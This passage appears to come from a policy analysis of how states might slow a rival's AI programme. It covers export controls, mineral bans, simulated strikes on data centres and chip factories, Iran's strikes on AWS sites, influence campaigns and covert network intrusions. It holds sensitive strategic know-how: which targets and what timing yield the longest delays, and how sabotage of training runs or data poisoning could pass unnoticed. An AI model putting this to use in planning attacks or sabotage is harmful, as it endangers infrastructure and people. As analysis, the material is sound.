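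Neither side can say what China would have done without the controls. Beijing had set up a large state fund for chips in 2014 and adopted targets for self-sufficiency in 2015, so some of Huawei's and SMIC's progress would have happened anyway. Chinese factories bought foreign tools in bulk while they still could, and in early 2024 China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales. Output from those machines depends on imports that may not be available again, even though it looks like self-reliance.

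The evidence that the controls work is just as hard to interpret. American laboratories had more capital, experience and paying customers before 2022, so a seven-month gap might have existed without any controls. Chinese developers may also be keeping the gap short by training on the answers of American models, as American companies accuse them of doing, which would make the controls look weaker than they are. In 2026 the Chinese government was also restricting imports of the H200, so China's shortage of compute that year was partly its own choice.

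Beijing's decision not to let its companies buy every H200 on offer is the clearest sign of what the controls provoked. It accepted slower AI progress in the short run so that Huawei would have customers, presumably because it expected Washington to change its mind again. Washington's repeated changes of policy gave it good reason to expect this. Chinese companies learned from each ban that American supply was unreliable, and each reversal let them buy more chips while they looked for alternatives. The United States therefore suffered much of the harm of a strict embargo without getting its full effect. In terms of the security dilemma, even a limited control can convince the target that it must never depend on the supplier again.

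The Soviet and French cases suggest that such determination does not guarantee success. But China has advantages that neither had: a huge civilian electronics industry, competition between companies, and engineers with experience of foreign factories. The CoCom record is therefore better evidence that denial can preserve an existing lag than that China's lag will last as long as the Soviet Union's did.

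### China's controls on minerals

China has its own scarce inputs to withhold. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* cites official American estimates that in 2025 China produced 99% of the world's primary gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, and led the world in germanium. Chipmakers use gallium and germanium in some specialised semiconductors. China also dominates rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets in motors and weapons.

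China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024, the day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. It added controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, and broadened them that October. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed a truce, and China suspended the ban on sales to American buyers and the October measures for a year. The general licensing requirements remained, as did a ban on supplying the American military, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

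No public evidence shows that these measures delayed American AI. Manufacturers use small quantities of gallium and germanium, and some supplies reached the United States through other countries, much as Nvidia's chips reached China. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on both metals would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01% of the economy. The restrictions on rare earths did more visible harm. Ford closed a car factory in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it had run out of rare-earth magnets.

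The mineral controls have been more useful in bargaining. The Straits Times says they helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. NDTV Profit describes a tacit bargain afterwards, in which the United States held off new technology restrictions and China kept the minerals flowing. Each side accused the other of cheating. American officials complained that magnets were arriving too slowly. Digi24's *Dincolo de strălucirea summitului*, a Romanian article based on Reuters reporting, found that rare earth shipments were still far below their earlier level in November 2026.

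The rule on remote access tested this bargain, because it was the sort of restriction that China's threat was supposed to prevent. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. Yet a week later the ministry extended the suspension of the mineral ban by two months. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a Chinese government researcher called this a sign of goodwill. China may also have wanted to preserve the threat's value, since using the ban would encourage Americans to develop other sources, just as the chip controls encouraged Huawei's customers. Trump was already claiming that the United States would have all the rare earths it needed within ten months. New mines and refineries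 usually take years, so the threat will probably remain useful for longer than that.

Because the extension is short, Beijing can still threaten to restore the ban. The suspension ends on 27 January 2027, about three weeks before data centres must obtain licences for their existing Chinese customers, so Beijing can decide whether to restore the ban before many of those customers lose access to their chips.

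## Simulations of attacks on data centres and chip factories

Export controls gradually remove part of a rival's compute, while missiles could remove far more in a day. No state has tried this against the United States or China, so estimates of the delay rely on simulations. One detailed simulation compares a future in which a country's stock of AI chips grows on trend with one in which an attacker destroys chips, chip factories or both.

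The simulated attacks delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years, or by at most three if they come in the last year before superintelligence. These delays are long compared with most of the nuclear cases, but they require attacks on dozens of sites. The target can also cancel much of the delay by reorganising its remaining chips.

### How the simulation works

The simulation measures progress in effective compute, which combines a developer's hardware with the quality of its algorithms:

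effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

If a new method can train an equally good model with half as many calculations, the developer's effective compute doubles even if it adds no chips. The simulated countries try to accumulate enough effective compute to train a superhuman AI researcher and then a superintelligence. Both milestones and the model of software progress come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, developers need chips to run experiments, so destroying chips also slows how quickly algorithms improve.

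Global compute grows as projected by Romeo Dean, an AI forecaster. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, on the assumption that Washington has partly blocked China from importing, smuggling and renting chips. Epoch AI's records of large computing clusters show how each country divides its chips among sites.

Each simulated attack removes a chosen percentage of a country's compute, regardless of how many buildings that would involve. The estimates of delay therefore don't depend on the rougher estimates of how many targets an attacker would have to hit.

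The results also depend on the AI Futures Project's view that AI will greatly speed up AI research. Someone who doubts this should expect software to make up for fewer of the lost chips, and so expect longer delays. But they would also have less reason to fear the rival's programme.

### Three sizes of attack

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres only | 50 to 90% of existing compute | Very short delay |
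| Minimal, supply chain only | Factories that make and package advanced chips | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but little effect late in the race |
| Medium | Data centres and the supply chain together | Similar peak delay, but the attack stays effective until later |
| Maximal | Both, followed by 90% of new compute every month | Longest delay |

The chip supply chain has fewer targets than the data centres. The world has at most about ten factories for the most advanced chips and their packaging, and the simulation's author thinks that destroying them would probably remove more than 90% of new compute for years. A medium attack would involve several dozen targets, some of them sites with several buildings to destroy. This is fewer than the hundreds of targets that a RAND analyst thought neither country could hit without nuclear weapons, but it would still be a large bombing campaign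 against a nuclear power.

China has more reason to attack because it is losing the race, but it would find an attack harder than the United States would. The United States has more data centres to hit, and China's armed forces are much less able to fight far from home. Destroying the chip factories would also slow China's own programme, and if the United States then retaliated against Chinese data centres, China could end up further behind than before.

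### Why future chips matter more than existing ones

A simplified version of the model shows why destroying data centres achieves so little. Suppose that a country's stock of chips triples every year and that its developers need three times today's stock, which they would therefore have in exactly one year. Call today's stock 1. After t years the stock would be 3ᵗ, of which 3ᵗ − 1 would be new. If a share a of the existing chips and a share b of the new supply survive an attack today, the country reaches the level it needs when

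a + b(3ᵗ − 1) = 3.

Rearranging gives

3ᵗ = 1 + (3 − a)/b,

and the delay is t − 1 years.

| Attack | a | b | 3ᵗ | t in years | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy 90% of existing chips | 0.1 | 1 | 3.9 | 1.24 | 3 months |
| Cut new supply by 90% | 1 | 0.1 | 21 | 2.77 | 21 months |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 30 | 3.10 | 25 months |
| Both, then destroy 90% of the chips that still arrive | 0.1 | 0.01 | 291 | 5.16 | 50 months |

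Two thirds of the chips the country needs have not yet been made when the attack comes. By the end of the year, it would be adding about 3.3 times today's stock of chips per year, so it could replace the missing 90% in about three months. Even destroying every existing chip would delay the country by only slightly more than three months.

If the attacker cuts the supply instead, the country has only 1.2 at the end of the year. It still needs 1.8 more and receives new chips at a tenth of the normal rate.

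The supply cut also has to be nearly complete. If a fifth of the supply survives instead of a tenth, the delay falls from 21 months to 14, and if half survives, it falls to less than six. An attacker that misses one important factory could lose much of the delay it wanted, whereas missing one data centre would barely shorten the delay.

The last row of the table corresponds to the maximal scenario, in which most chips are never made and most of the rest are destroyed after delivery. The simplified model gives a delay of more than four years, while the simulation gives at most three for an attack this late. One reason is that algorithms keep improving in the simulation while the country waits for chips.

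### Giving the surviving chips to one project

Several companies normally share a country's AI chips and use many of them to serve customers. After an attack, the government could take over most of the surviving chips and give them to the leading developer. In the simulation, that developer receives 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of all later additions, and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack. After a lighter attack on the supply chain, superintelligence can arrive earlier than it would have without the attack.

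Suppose, in the simplified model, that the leading company had a quarter of the country's chips before the attack. If it has 90% of the surviving chips afterwards, its share is 3.6 times as large as before, and the delay from the combined attack falls from 25 months to 11. The simulation also assumes that customers were using 37% of the leading company's compute. If the company stops serving them, the delay falls further, to six months.

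If the attacker had hit only the factories, the company's stock of chips would have jumped from 0.25 to 0.9 as soon as the government intervened. The company needed only 0.75, which it would otherwise have reached a year later. A blockade of Taiwan meant to slow the Americans could therefore give their best laboratory enough chips a year early.

This probably exaggerates how quickly a government could act. Engineers would need time to make chips of different types, in different places, work together. The chips' owners would resist, and the leading company would lose the customers who had been paying for its expansion. The government might also have centralised the chips without an attack, once it was convinced that superintelligence was near. In that case the attack would not have caused the earlier date, because T₀ would have been earlier too.

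### Investors and software

The simulation assumes that the target keeps building data centres on its original schedule, with public money if necessary. Without that money, private investors might build less. If an attack destroyed 90% of existing chips and also frightened investors into halving new supply, the delay in the simplified model would be nine months instead of three. If the target's government instead raised new supply by half, perhaps by buying chips intended for other countries, its developers would reach the required level about a week early.

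The Carnegie Endowment financial model in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) provides some evidence of how investors might react to the threat of attack. In the model, the United Arab Emirates would drop to fourth place among the countries compared if a war delayed projects there by a year and a half. A one-year delay would cost an American site about three times as much as moderate tariffs on servers. So a credible threat of attack could drive investment away from a small country. It would do less harm to a large one, where investors could move to a safer region and the government could insure them.

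Software progress could shorten or lengthen the delay. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, whatever happens to the chips, the delay from the combined attack falls from 25 months to 13, and the delay from attacking supply alone falls from 21 months to less than eight. Under the same assumption, destroying only existing chips causes a delay of less than two months.

Progress might be much faster once AI does the research. The median guess in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after a company fully automated its research. If that growth were steady, a developer that lost 90% of its chips would make up for the loss in two months.

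But the AI researchers would themselves run on those chips. If an attack cut their speed to a tenth, three months of work would take 30 months unless the developer found more chips. The delay therefore depends more on whether automated research relies mainly on ideas or on running experiments than on whether the attacker destroys 80% or 90% of the data centres. Nobody has yet measured how much a fully automated laboratory would rely on each.

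### A qualitative model of the same contest

In *AI Sovereignty*, Timothy Clancy of the University of Maryland and Asmeret Naugle of Sandia National Laboratories modelled other inputs to AI as well as chips. Help Net Security reported their research in June 2026 in *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Their model is a causal loop diagram, in which arrows show how each quantity raises or lowers others. Chips, electricity and water determine how much computing a country can do, and training new AI models also requires data and skilled workers. When demand for an input exceeds supply, the country invests in more of it, but the new supply arrives after a delay that varies by input.

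Each of the two rivals in the model can increase its own inputs or reduce the other's. An attacker therefore gains little by destroying something the target has in surplus. If new chips are waiting in warehouses for a power connection, destroying some of them may not slow the target, but damaging the power supply would. The strike simulation tracks only compute, so it could miss such effects.

Clancy and Naugle do not estimate how long any attack would delay a country. Their diagram has no numbers, and they intend to build a quantitative simulation later. They also assume that AI will become an instrument of national power and that states will compete over it, so the model cannot show whether such a contest is likely.

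The qualitative model leaves out better chipmaking machines, more efficient training and new data centre designs. As a result, a country's AI capability in the model grows quickly and then levels off as the country runs out of resources. In the strike simulation, by contrast, software progress can make up for a shortage of chips. The qualitative model therefore probably overstates how effective attacks on resources would be.

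The simulations also omit some cheaper forms of sabotage, including corrupting training data and tampering with chips before delivery. Help Net Security cites research in which the number of corrupted samples needed to compromise a model stayed nearly constant as the training data grew. This suggests that a larger project is not necessarily safer, although damaging a model's behaviour is different from delaying its developer by a given number of months.

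### How concentrated the targets are

The supplement to the paper lists 11 large AI data centres, using Epoch AI's estimates. Together they have the computing power of about three million H100s, and the three largest account for 46% of it. Ten are in the United States. Two towns have two of these each, and those four sites have 45% of the ten sites' capacity.

An attacker could therefore destroy nearly half of this capacity by hitting a few places. Destroying 90% of it would be much harder, because the attacker would have to hit eight of the ten American sites. The list leaves out eight projects with incomplete data, as well as the many smaller data centres that could take over some of the work. It includes only one Chinese site, too few to judge how concentrated China's computing is.

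Such lists go out of date quickly. The supplement puts the power use of Colossus 2, an xAI data centre in Memphis, at 279 megawatts. By September 2026 Epoch AI ranked it as the largest operating AI data centre in the world, at about 946 megawatts. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the site has clearly grown a great deal in less than a year.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on managing AI systems, identifies Northern Virginia, North Texas and Phoenix as places with too much AI compute in one market, but gives no figures. None of the 11 sites is in Northern Virginia or Phoenix. The regions where an attack would most disrupt ordinary business may therefore differ from those where it would most slow the training of new models.

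Older data centres could only partly replace modern ones lost in an attack. A rack of AI servers can draw up to 250 kilowatts, and racks above about 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, which older buildings generally lack. A developer could use the older sites for lighter work, such as answering customers' questions, and keep its remaining modern sites for research.

### Rebuilding and hardening

A company can build a data centre quickly if it has chips and power. In 2024 xAI said it had installed the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus data centre in a disused factory in 122 days. A new site without a building or a grid connection would normally take longer. A rebuilt data centre would also need replacement chips, which make up most of the cost.

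Chip factories take years to build. TSMC began work on its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Repairing a damaged factory can be much faster. After the 2011 earthquake, the Japanese chipmaker Renesas restarted its Naka plant in about three months and restored normal supplies in roughly six, with help from carmakers that needed its chips, though the building and much of the equipment had survived. A factory that lost its most advanced lithography machines would have to wait for replacements from ASML, which delivers only a few dozen a year.

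The attacker's 21-month delay depends on this difference, because new supply has to stay 90% lower for nearly three years. If supply recovered fully after one year, the delay would be five months, and if it recovered after two years, 13 months. Chips already on their way to data centres when the factories were hit would also shorten the delay. If they kept deliveries normal for six months, even a lasting cut would cause a delay of 17 months instead of 21.

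The target can prepare by protecting its sites or building more of them. But an underground data centre can take up to five times as long to build as one above ground, so moving everything underground could delay a country longer than most of these attacks would. A government would do better to protect one research site and leave ordinary commercial data centres above ground.

Spreading chips across many sites makes them harder to attack, but splitting one training run between distant sites makes it slower. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms, hardware and distributed training will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for advancing frontier AI. If so, an attacker would have to find many more sites, most of which would look like ordinary commercial buildings.

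A state that fears attack would gain more from spare chip factories than from buried data centres. In the simplified model, raising the chip supply that survives an attack from 10% to 20% saves seven months, while protecting every existing chip from the combined attack saves only four. Spare factories would also protect against a blockade or an earthquake, and a rival would be less likely to see them as preparation for a secret race.

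### Knowing when to strike

In the worked example, the attacker knows that its rival is exactly one year away. The next table shows what happens if the same attacks come earlier or later.

| Time left before the rival has enough chips | Delay from destroying 90% of existing chips | Delay from cutting new supply by 90% | Delay from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 month | 24 months | 25 months |
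| 1 year | 3 months | 21 months | 25 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 13 months | 25 months |
| 1 month | 7 months | 6 months | 25 months |

An attack on the factories becomes less useful the later it comes, because the rival has already installed more of the chips it needs. A combined attack on factories and data centres causes a delay of 25 months whenever it happens, because it leaves the rival with a lasting loss of 90% of its chips, and a stock that triples yearly takes 25 months to grow tenfold. But a later attack has to hit more data centres, and these are on the rival's own territory.

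The easiest time to attack is therefore early, when hitting the factories is enough and the attacker can leave the rival's mainland data centres alone. But at that stage the rival's models may be useful office assistants with no obvious military importance. The attacker would be starting a war over a forecast that its own generals and allies might not believe. It would have better evidence once AI systems were doing most of their own research or finding new ways to attack computer networks, but by then the chips would have been installed.

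The simulation's author thinks China would consider such an attack only if its leaders were convinced that the Americans were about to build superintelligence, that they would use it to overpower China, and that the risk of American retaliation was acceptable. China is most likely to be sure of the first two points late in the race, when an attack would have to hit the most targets and would therefore be most likely to bring massive retaliation.

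A government may also not get a year's warning. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that stopping a dangerous project depends on recognising it in time. A government that believed it had a year left and attacked only the factories would expect to gain 21 months. It would gain six months if its rival was really one month away, and nothing if the rival had already trained the system.

Faster growth in compute leaves less time to respond, even when the warning is accurate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI, calculates the time a government has to decide on a response by subtracting the time needed to carry it out from the time a follower needs to catch up. If catching up takes 12 months and the response takes four, the government has eight months to decide. If more compute cuts the catch-up time to six months, it has only two. The paper adds that responding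 in time may be even harder when the leader breaks an agreement, if 12 months of development at full speed would give it a decisive advantage.

Even a well-timed attack might not provide useful time for safety work. A target that accepted inspectors only under threat of more bombing would have a strong reason to deceive them, so a two-year delay after an attack could improve safety much less than two years of agreed restraint.

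## Recorded attacks and covert campaigns against computing infrastructure

The simulated attackers all want to slow a rival's AI programme, but real attacks on computing infrastructure have mostly had other aims, or aims that outsiders can only infer. States have bombed data centres, spread propaganda against them and broken into networks the centres depend on. Only the propaganda seems intended mainly to hold a rival back, and there is little sign that it worked.

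### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations. A nearby explosion also damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

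AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones with separate power and cooling, so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once. Several large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the delivery service Careem reported disruption. But the disruption stayed local, unlike the software faults that have interrupted AWS services worldwide (AP, *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026).

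AWS at first expected repairs to take at least a day. Later in the spring it was telling customers to expect several months, Tom's Hardware reported. The drones had damaged the buildings and their power supply, and in places the water used to put out fires had caused more damage. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones. It promised its next report on Bahrain for early 2027, so the Bahrain outage could last close to a year.

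Bahrain suffered more because the attacks continued. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) describes reports of a second, drone-linked disruption in late March, although the AWS status page did not list a new event. On 1 April Bahrain's interior ministry said that an Iranian attack had started a fire at the premises of a company it did not name. *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) recounts that an anonymous source told the Financial Times the company was Amazon. AWS later confirmed that a second Bahrain zone had failed in April and taken the whole region offline, which makes the source's account credible.

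Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of its armed forces, said it had also hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iranian media reported that the Amazon site in Bahrain had been "destroyed" (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026). On 21 July the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain infrastructure again, this time with cruise missiles, but nobody could independently verify this (Altawell, *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026). Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for more than three months, so any strike would have made repairs harder without interrupting services.

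### What Iran was trying to achieve

Iran's Fars News Agency said that the first attack deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because such centres support American forces. Fortune (2026) reports that the American military runs some of its work on AWS, including the use of Anthropic's AI model Claude for certain intelligence tasks. But an Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that the military keeps its sensitive data in facilities inside the United States, and that the strikes might at most have affected contractors' data and other non-operational material.

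Iran's explanation also fits the damage poorly. Iran gave it for the Bahrain site, which no drone hit directly, but not for the two Emirati sites that drones did hit. Help Net Security attributes the Bahrain damage to debris from a drone that had been shot down. Iran may have aimed at the site and had its drone intercepted, or it may have damaged the site by accident and come up with a military reason afterwards.

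A month later Iran gave a different reason. On 31 March the IRGC named 18 companies as targets, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and the Emirati AI company G42, and told their employees to leave their workplaces. It accused American technology and AI companies of helping to find people for assassination, according to NewsGhana's *Iran Strikes Tech Infrastructure After Threatening Nvidia, Apple and Google* (2026). Iran therefore presented the strikes that followed as retaliation.

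Neither reason has anything to do with winning a computing race. Iran had no advanced AI programme that could have overtaken the American one while AWS repaired its buildings. The sites Iran hit served banks, shops and government offices, and there is no public evidence that anyone was training a frontier model in them.

In the spring, Iran threatened but did not attack one target that mattered more to AI, Stargate UAE. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate this $30 billion data centre in Abu Dhabi, which was under construction during the war. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned Gulf governments and investors not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that he accused of aiding attacks on Iran. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that he wanted a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish those who ignored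 the warning. Iran was trying to deny these companies inputs that it does not itself supply. This would slow American companies if it worked, but the stated purpose was to punish them for their part in the war.

### A long outage and a short delay

Iran's strikes put parts of two of AWS's 39 regions out of service for more than half a year, but their effect on American AI progress was probably too small to measure. Most customers had restored their work in other regions by September. Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The strikes may still have caused some delay, because computing power was scarce and the customers who moved took up capacity that others could have used.

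The strikes are much stronger evidence of vulnerability. AWS had planned for fires and power cuts, which seldom affect two separate zones on the same day, but an attacker can choose to hit both. The zones in a region are at most 100 kilometres apart so that data can pass between them quickly, which leaves all of them within range of the same drones. Guards, fences and cameras keep intruders out but cannot stop an attack from the air. AWS had to repair the sites during the war, and the same damage might have kept them offline for less time in peacetime.

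Iran was already under attack, so it did not have to weigh the risk of starting a war. Its targets were a short flight away, in countries without nuclear weapons. A government that wanted to bomb frontier data centres in the United States or China would have none of these advantages. The strikes make it more believable that a few drones could disable a large data centre for months, but they provide very little evidence about whether a great power would order such an attack or how much time it would gain.

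### Where to build the next ones

After the attacks, work continued on projects in the Gulf worth more than $100 billion, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM. Some projects ran late, partly because the Strait of Hormuz was closed and partly because data centre builders everywhere were competing for the same parts. G42's data centre company expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE by the end of 2026, the year its backers had announced before the war. An executive told The National that Oracle was adding sites in the UAE and Saudi Arabia but did not want to reveal all the locations (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

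Later projects may suffer more. An industry consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about new investment in the region. But he warned against treating the war as the main influence on the Gulf's prospects, because developers were equally unsure whether they would find enough customers there.

The UAE is considering spreading its planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country instead of building it on one site in Abu Dhabi, which would make it harder to destroy. Nets and jamming equipment are cheaper protections, while air defences and underground construction are expensive enough to threaten a site's profits. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who had opposed building American AI data centres in the Gulf before the war, calls them "soft targets".

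*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) asks which kinds of computing the United States can safely place in which countries, but does not yet recommend any sites. Its most useful distinction is between training a model and running it for customers. Customers get faster answers from a nearby data centre, whereas training can take place almost anywhere. This suggests keeping the largest training sites at home, where very few states could bomb them, and accepting more risk for overseas data centres that run models for customers. If Iran had destroyed one of those, the company could have served its customers from another data centre, a little more slowly.

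Brookings also considers dangers other than physical attack. A host government could demand access to data, and if American companies came to depend on its data centres, it could use that dependence as leverage in a dispute. The United States might also feel obliged to defend the sites, as it does with Taiwan's chip factories. A treaty could reduce the legal risks, but the host cannot guarantee that a third country's drones will not get through.

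Slow grid connections, a shortage of construction workers and public opposition also hinder building at home. Some American counties have already suspended new data centres, and several states are considering doing the same. A rival has reason to encourage this opposition because it slows construction at home and because projects that move abroad as a result may be easier to attack.

### Chinese accounts and American opposition

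On 27 August 2026 the social media company X said it had found about 200,000 accounts it suspected of belonging to Chinese influence operations. About 200 of them had posted about American data centres. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) describes posts about strain on the electricity grid and rising bills, and cartoons of data centre owners getting rich at the public's expense. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has an AI company that needs data centres, so X is not a neutral investigator.

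OpenAI had reported something similar in June. It banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that had produced material for covert campaigns, including claims that data centres were raising electricity prices. The campaigns attracted little attention. According to a Wall Street Journal column republished by the Hindustan Times, a member of OpenAI's investigation team said some of the posts had "like three views". He thought the operation was worth disclosing because it showed what the people behind it wanted, and because there might be others.

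Opposition to data centres is far too widespread for these accounts to have caused it. In an early August survey by the University of Pennsylvania, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points since the winter. That rise represents roughly 32 million adults, so each of the 200 accounts would have had to persuade about 160,000 people. A YouGov survey later that month found that 47% thought new data centres were bad for the country and 24% thought they were good. Democrats were the most likely to think they were bad, at about 60%, but a third of Republicans did too.

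American politicians nevertheless emphasised the foreign connection. In June the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers to brief it on alleged Chinese, Russian and Iranian propaganda against data centres. Its letter cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or blocked projects worth $45.8 billion in Virginia alone. That figure covers all opposition, and nobody has shown that foreign accounts were responsible for any of it. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said the Chinese Communist Party was "working overtime to derail America's lead in AI". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dismissed worries about water use as "propaganda by our adversaries", and Donald Trump said that China "could not be happier" with the movement against data centres.

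The movement is not Chinese just because China might welcome it, though Trump may well be right about what China would like. People who worry about their electricity bills have a reason to object even if a Chinese account agrees with them, and the Hindustan Times column warns that calling them dupes could make them angrier. OpenAI said that people had real concerns and that it needed to earn their trust. The accusations may also have helped the campaign, since some of the posts had reached only three people before a president and a senator drew national attention to the subject.

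The accounts' purpose is less certain than the accusers suggest. The researcher Andy Masley, who has worked hard to rebut claims about data centres' water use, thought the network looked more like an ordinary bot farm chasing attention. Consistent with his view, 99.9% of the suspected accounts were posting about other things. OpenAI's evidence is somewhat stronger, because the company could see what users had asked ChatGPT to write. A deliberate Chinese attempt to slow American AI is therefore plausible, but if there was one, it was small and added almost nothing to the delay that local opposition was already causing.

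### Access that could be used for sabotage later

In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state-backed group it called Volt Typhoon had broken into networks in Guam, an American territory with important military bases, and elsewhere in the United States. In February 2024 American security agencies said the group had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications organisations and kept its access to some of them for at least five years.

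The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war. Many of the targets had little information worth stealing, and the hackers seemed more interested in reaching systems that control physical equipment. They used software already on the victims' computers, which made them hard to distinguish from legitimate staff. China denies responsibility, and in 2024 a Chinese government cybersecurity centre claimed that the United States had invented the story. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to admitting the intrusions in a private meeting and had linked the attacks to American support for Taiwan.

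Volt Typhoon is more likely to be preparing for a war over Taiwan than for a race to AGI. The group began its work before most governments paid much attention to advanced AI, and its known targets include small utilities far from any large data centre. But the same kind of access could later be used for either purpose, since a state that can switch off a power station or a water supply can also stop a data centre that depends on it.

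China makes similar accusations against the United States. In 2022 it accused the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying agency, of hacking a Chinese university that does military research. In October 2025 it said the NSA had spent years breaking into the national centre that keeps China's official time, first through employees' phones and then through the centre's internal network. Errors in the official time could disrupt power grids, communications and financial trading. China published technical details, but outsiders could not confirm who was responsible, and the United States did not admit to the operation.

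Each government accuses the other of gaining access, but neither has shown that the other used it to cause damage. A hacker who wants to learn how a power grid works leaves much the same traces as one who wants to turn it off, so the victim has to guess the intent. The victim is likely to suspect preparation for an attack if the two countries already expect to sabotage each other.

AI companies appear to be easy targets for this sort of intrusion. Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises the American government, spent a year studying AI data centre security and concluded in 2025 that all such centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two weaknesses that could have let a foreign state steal the company's models. Someone had reported one on the company's internal messaging system, but it remained unfixed for months. OpenAI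 told TIME that the claims seemed out of date. The Harrises also heard that security at leading laboratories had improved over the previous year but was still far too weak to stop a state.

The Harrises' report describes two actual attacks. In one, an intruder stole intellectual property from a large American company's AI data centre. In the other, an attacker unsuccessfully targeted a component whose failure would have shut a similar site for months. The second comes closest to sabotage of an AI project, though an extortionist or a disgruntled employee could have had the same target. The Harrises learned of both attacks through conversations with officials and data centre operators, and the published account names neither the companies nor the attackers.

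DeepSeek may have been another victim. In January 2025, as its chatbot was becoming popular around the world, the company limited new registrations and blamed large malicious attacks. Chinese state media reported that some of the attacks came from internet addresses in the United States, but these addresses don't identify the attackers, because criminals routinely use other people's computers. The attacks interfered with registration for a few days and had no known effect on the development of DeepSeek's models.

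### Telling sabotage from ordinary failure

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a state sabotaging an AI developer, chip factory or training run to slow it down. This is only weak evidence that such sabotage has not happened, because a successful covert attack would look like bad luck, and a victim that discovered it might not disclose it.

AWS initially described the effects of the 1 March drone strikes as a localised power issue and mentioned drones only later, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. The confusion did not last, because drone strikes leave visible damage. Help Net Security notes that an attacker who interferes with cooling, power controls or the supply of parts leaves less evidence of who was responsible.

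Malware linked to a state can infect a chipmaker by accident, so its presence can wrongly suggest a deliberate attack. In August 2018 a variant of WannaCry, a computer virus that the American government attributes to North Korea, stopped production at several TSMC factories in Taiwan for up to three days. TSMC traced the infection to a mistake in installing software on a new machine, and there was no sign that anyone had aimed the virus at the company.

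Training runs fail so often that sabotage could easily pass for ordinary faults. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or almost eight a day. It attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A saboteur who caused 10% more interruptions would have added 42 over the whole period, while chance alone could easily move the total by 20 or so in either direction (roughly the square root of 419). Meta would have needed most of the 54 days to notice anything unusual, even if it had known the normal rate exactly.

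But sabotage this discreet would have achieved very little. Meta's chips spent more than 90% of the period on useful training, so all the interruptions together took up less than five and a half days, and 10% more of them would have added about half a day. Increasing the interruptions by half would have delayed training by less than three days, and Meta could have noticed the change within a week.

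A saboteur could waste much more time by introducing small errors into the calculations or the training data. The developer might not notice until the end, and would probably blame its own methods first, as the managers at Natanz did with Stuxnet. The attacker would also struggle to tell how much of a disappointing result it had caused.

Slow deliveries are just as ambiguous. The Harrises would take longer waits for Chinese generators and transformers as a sign that Beijing was diverting them, but the worldwide building boom is already causing delays, so longer waits would not prove diversion.

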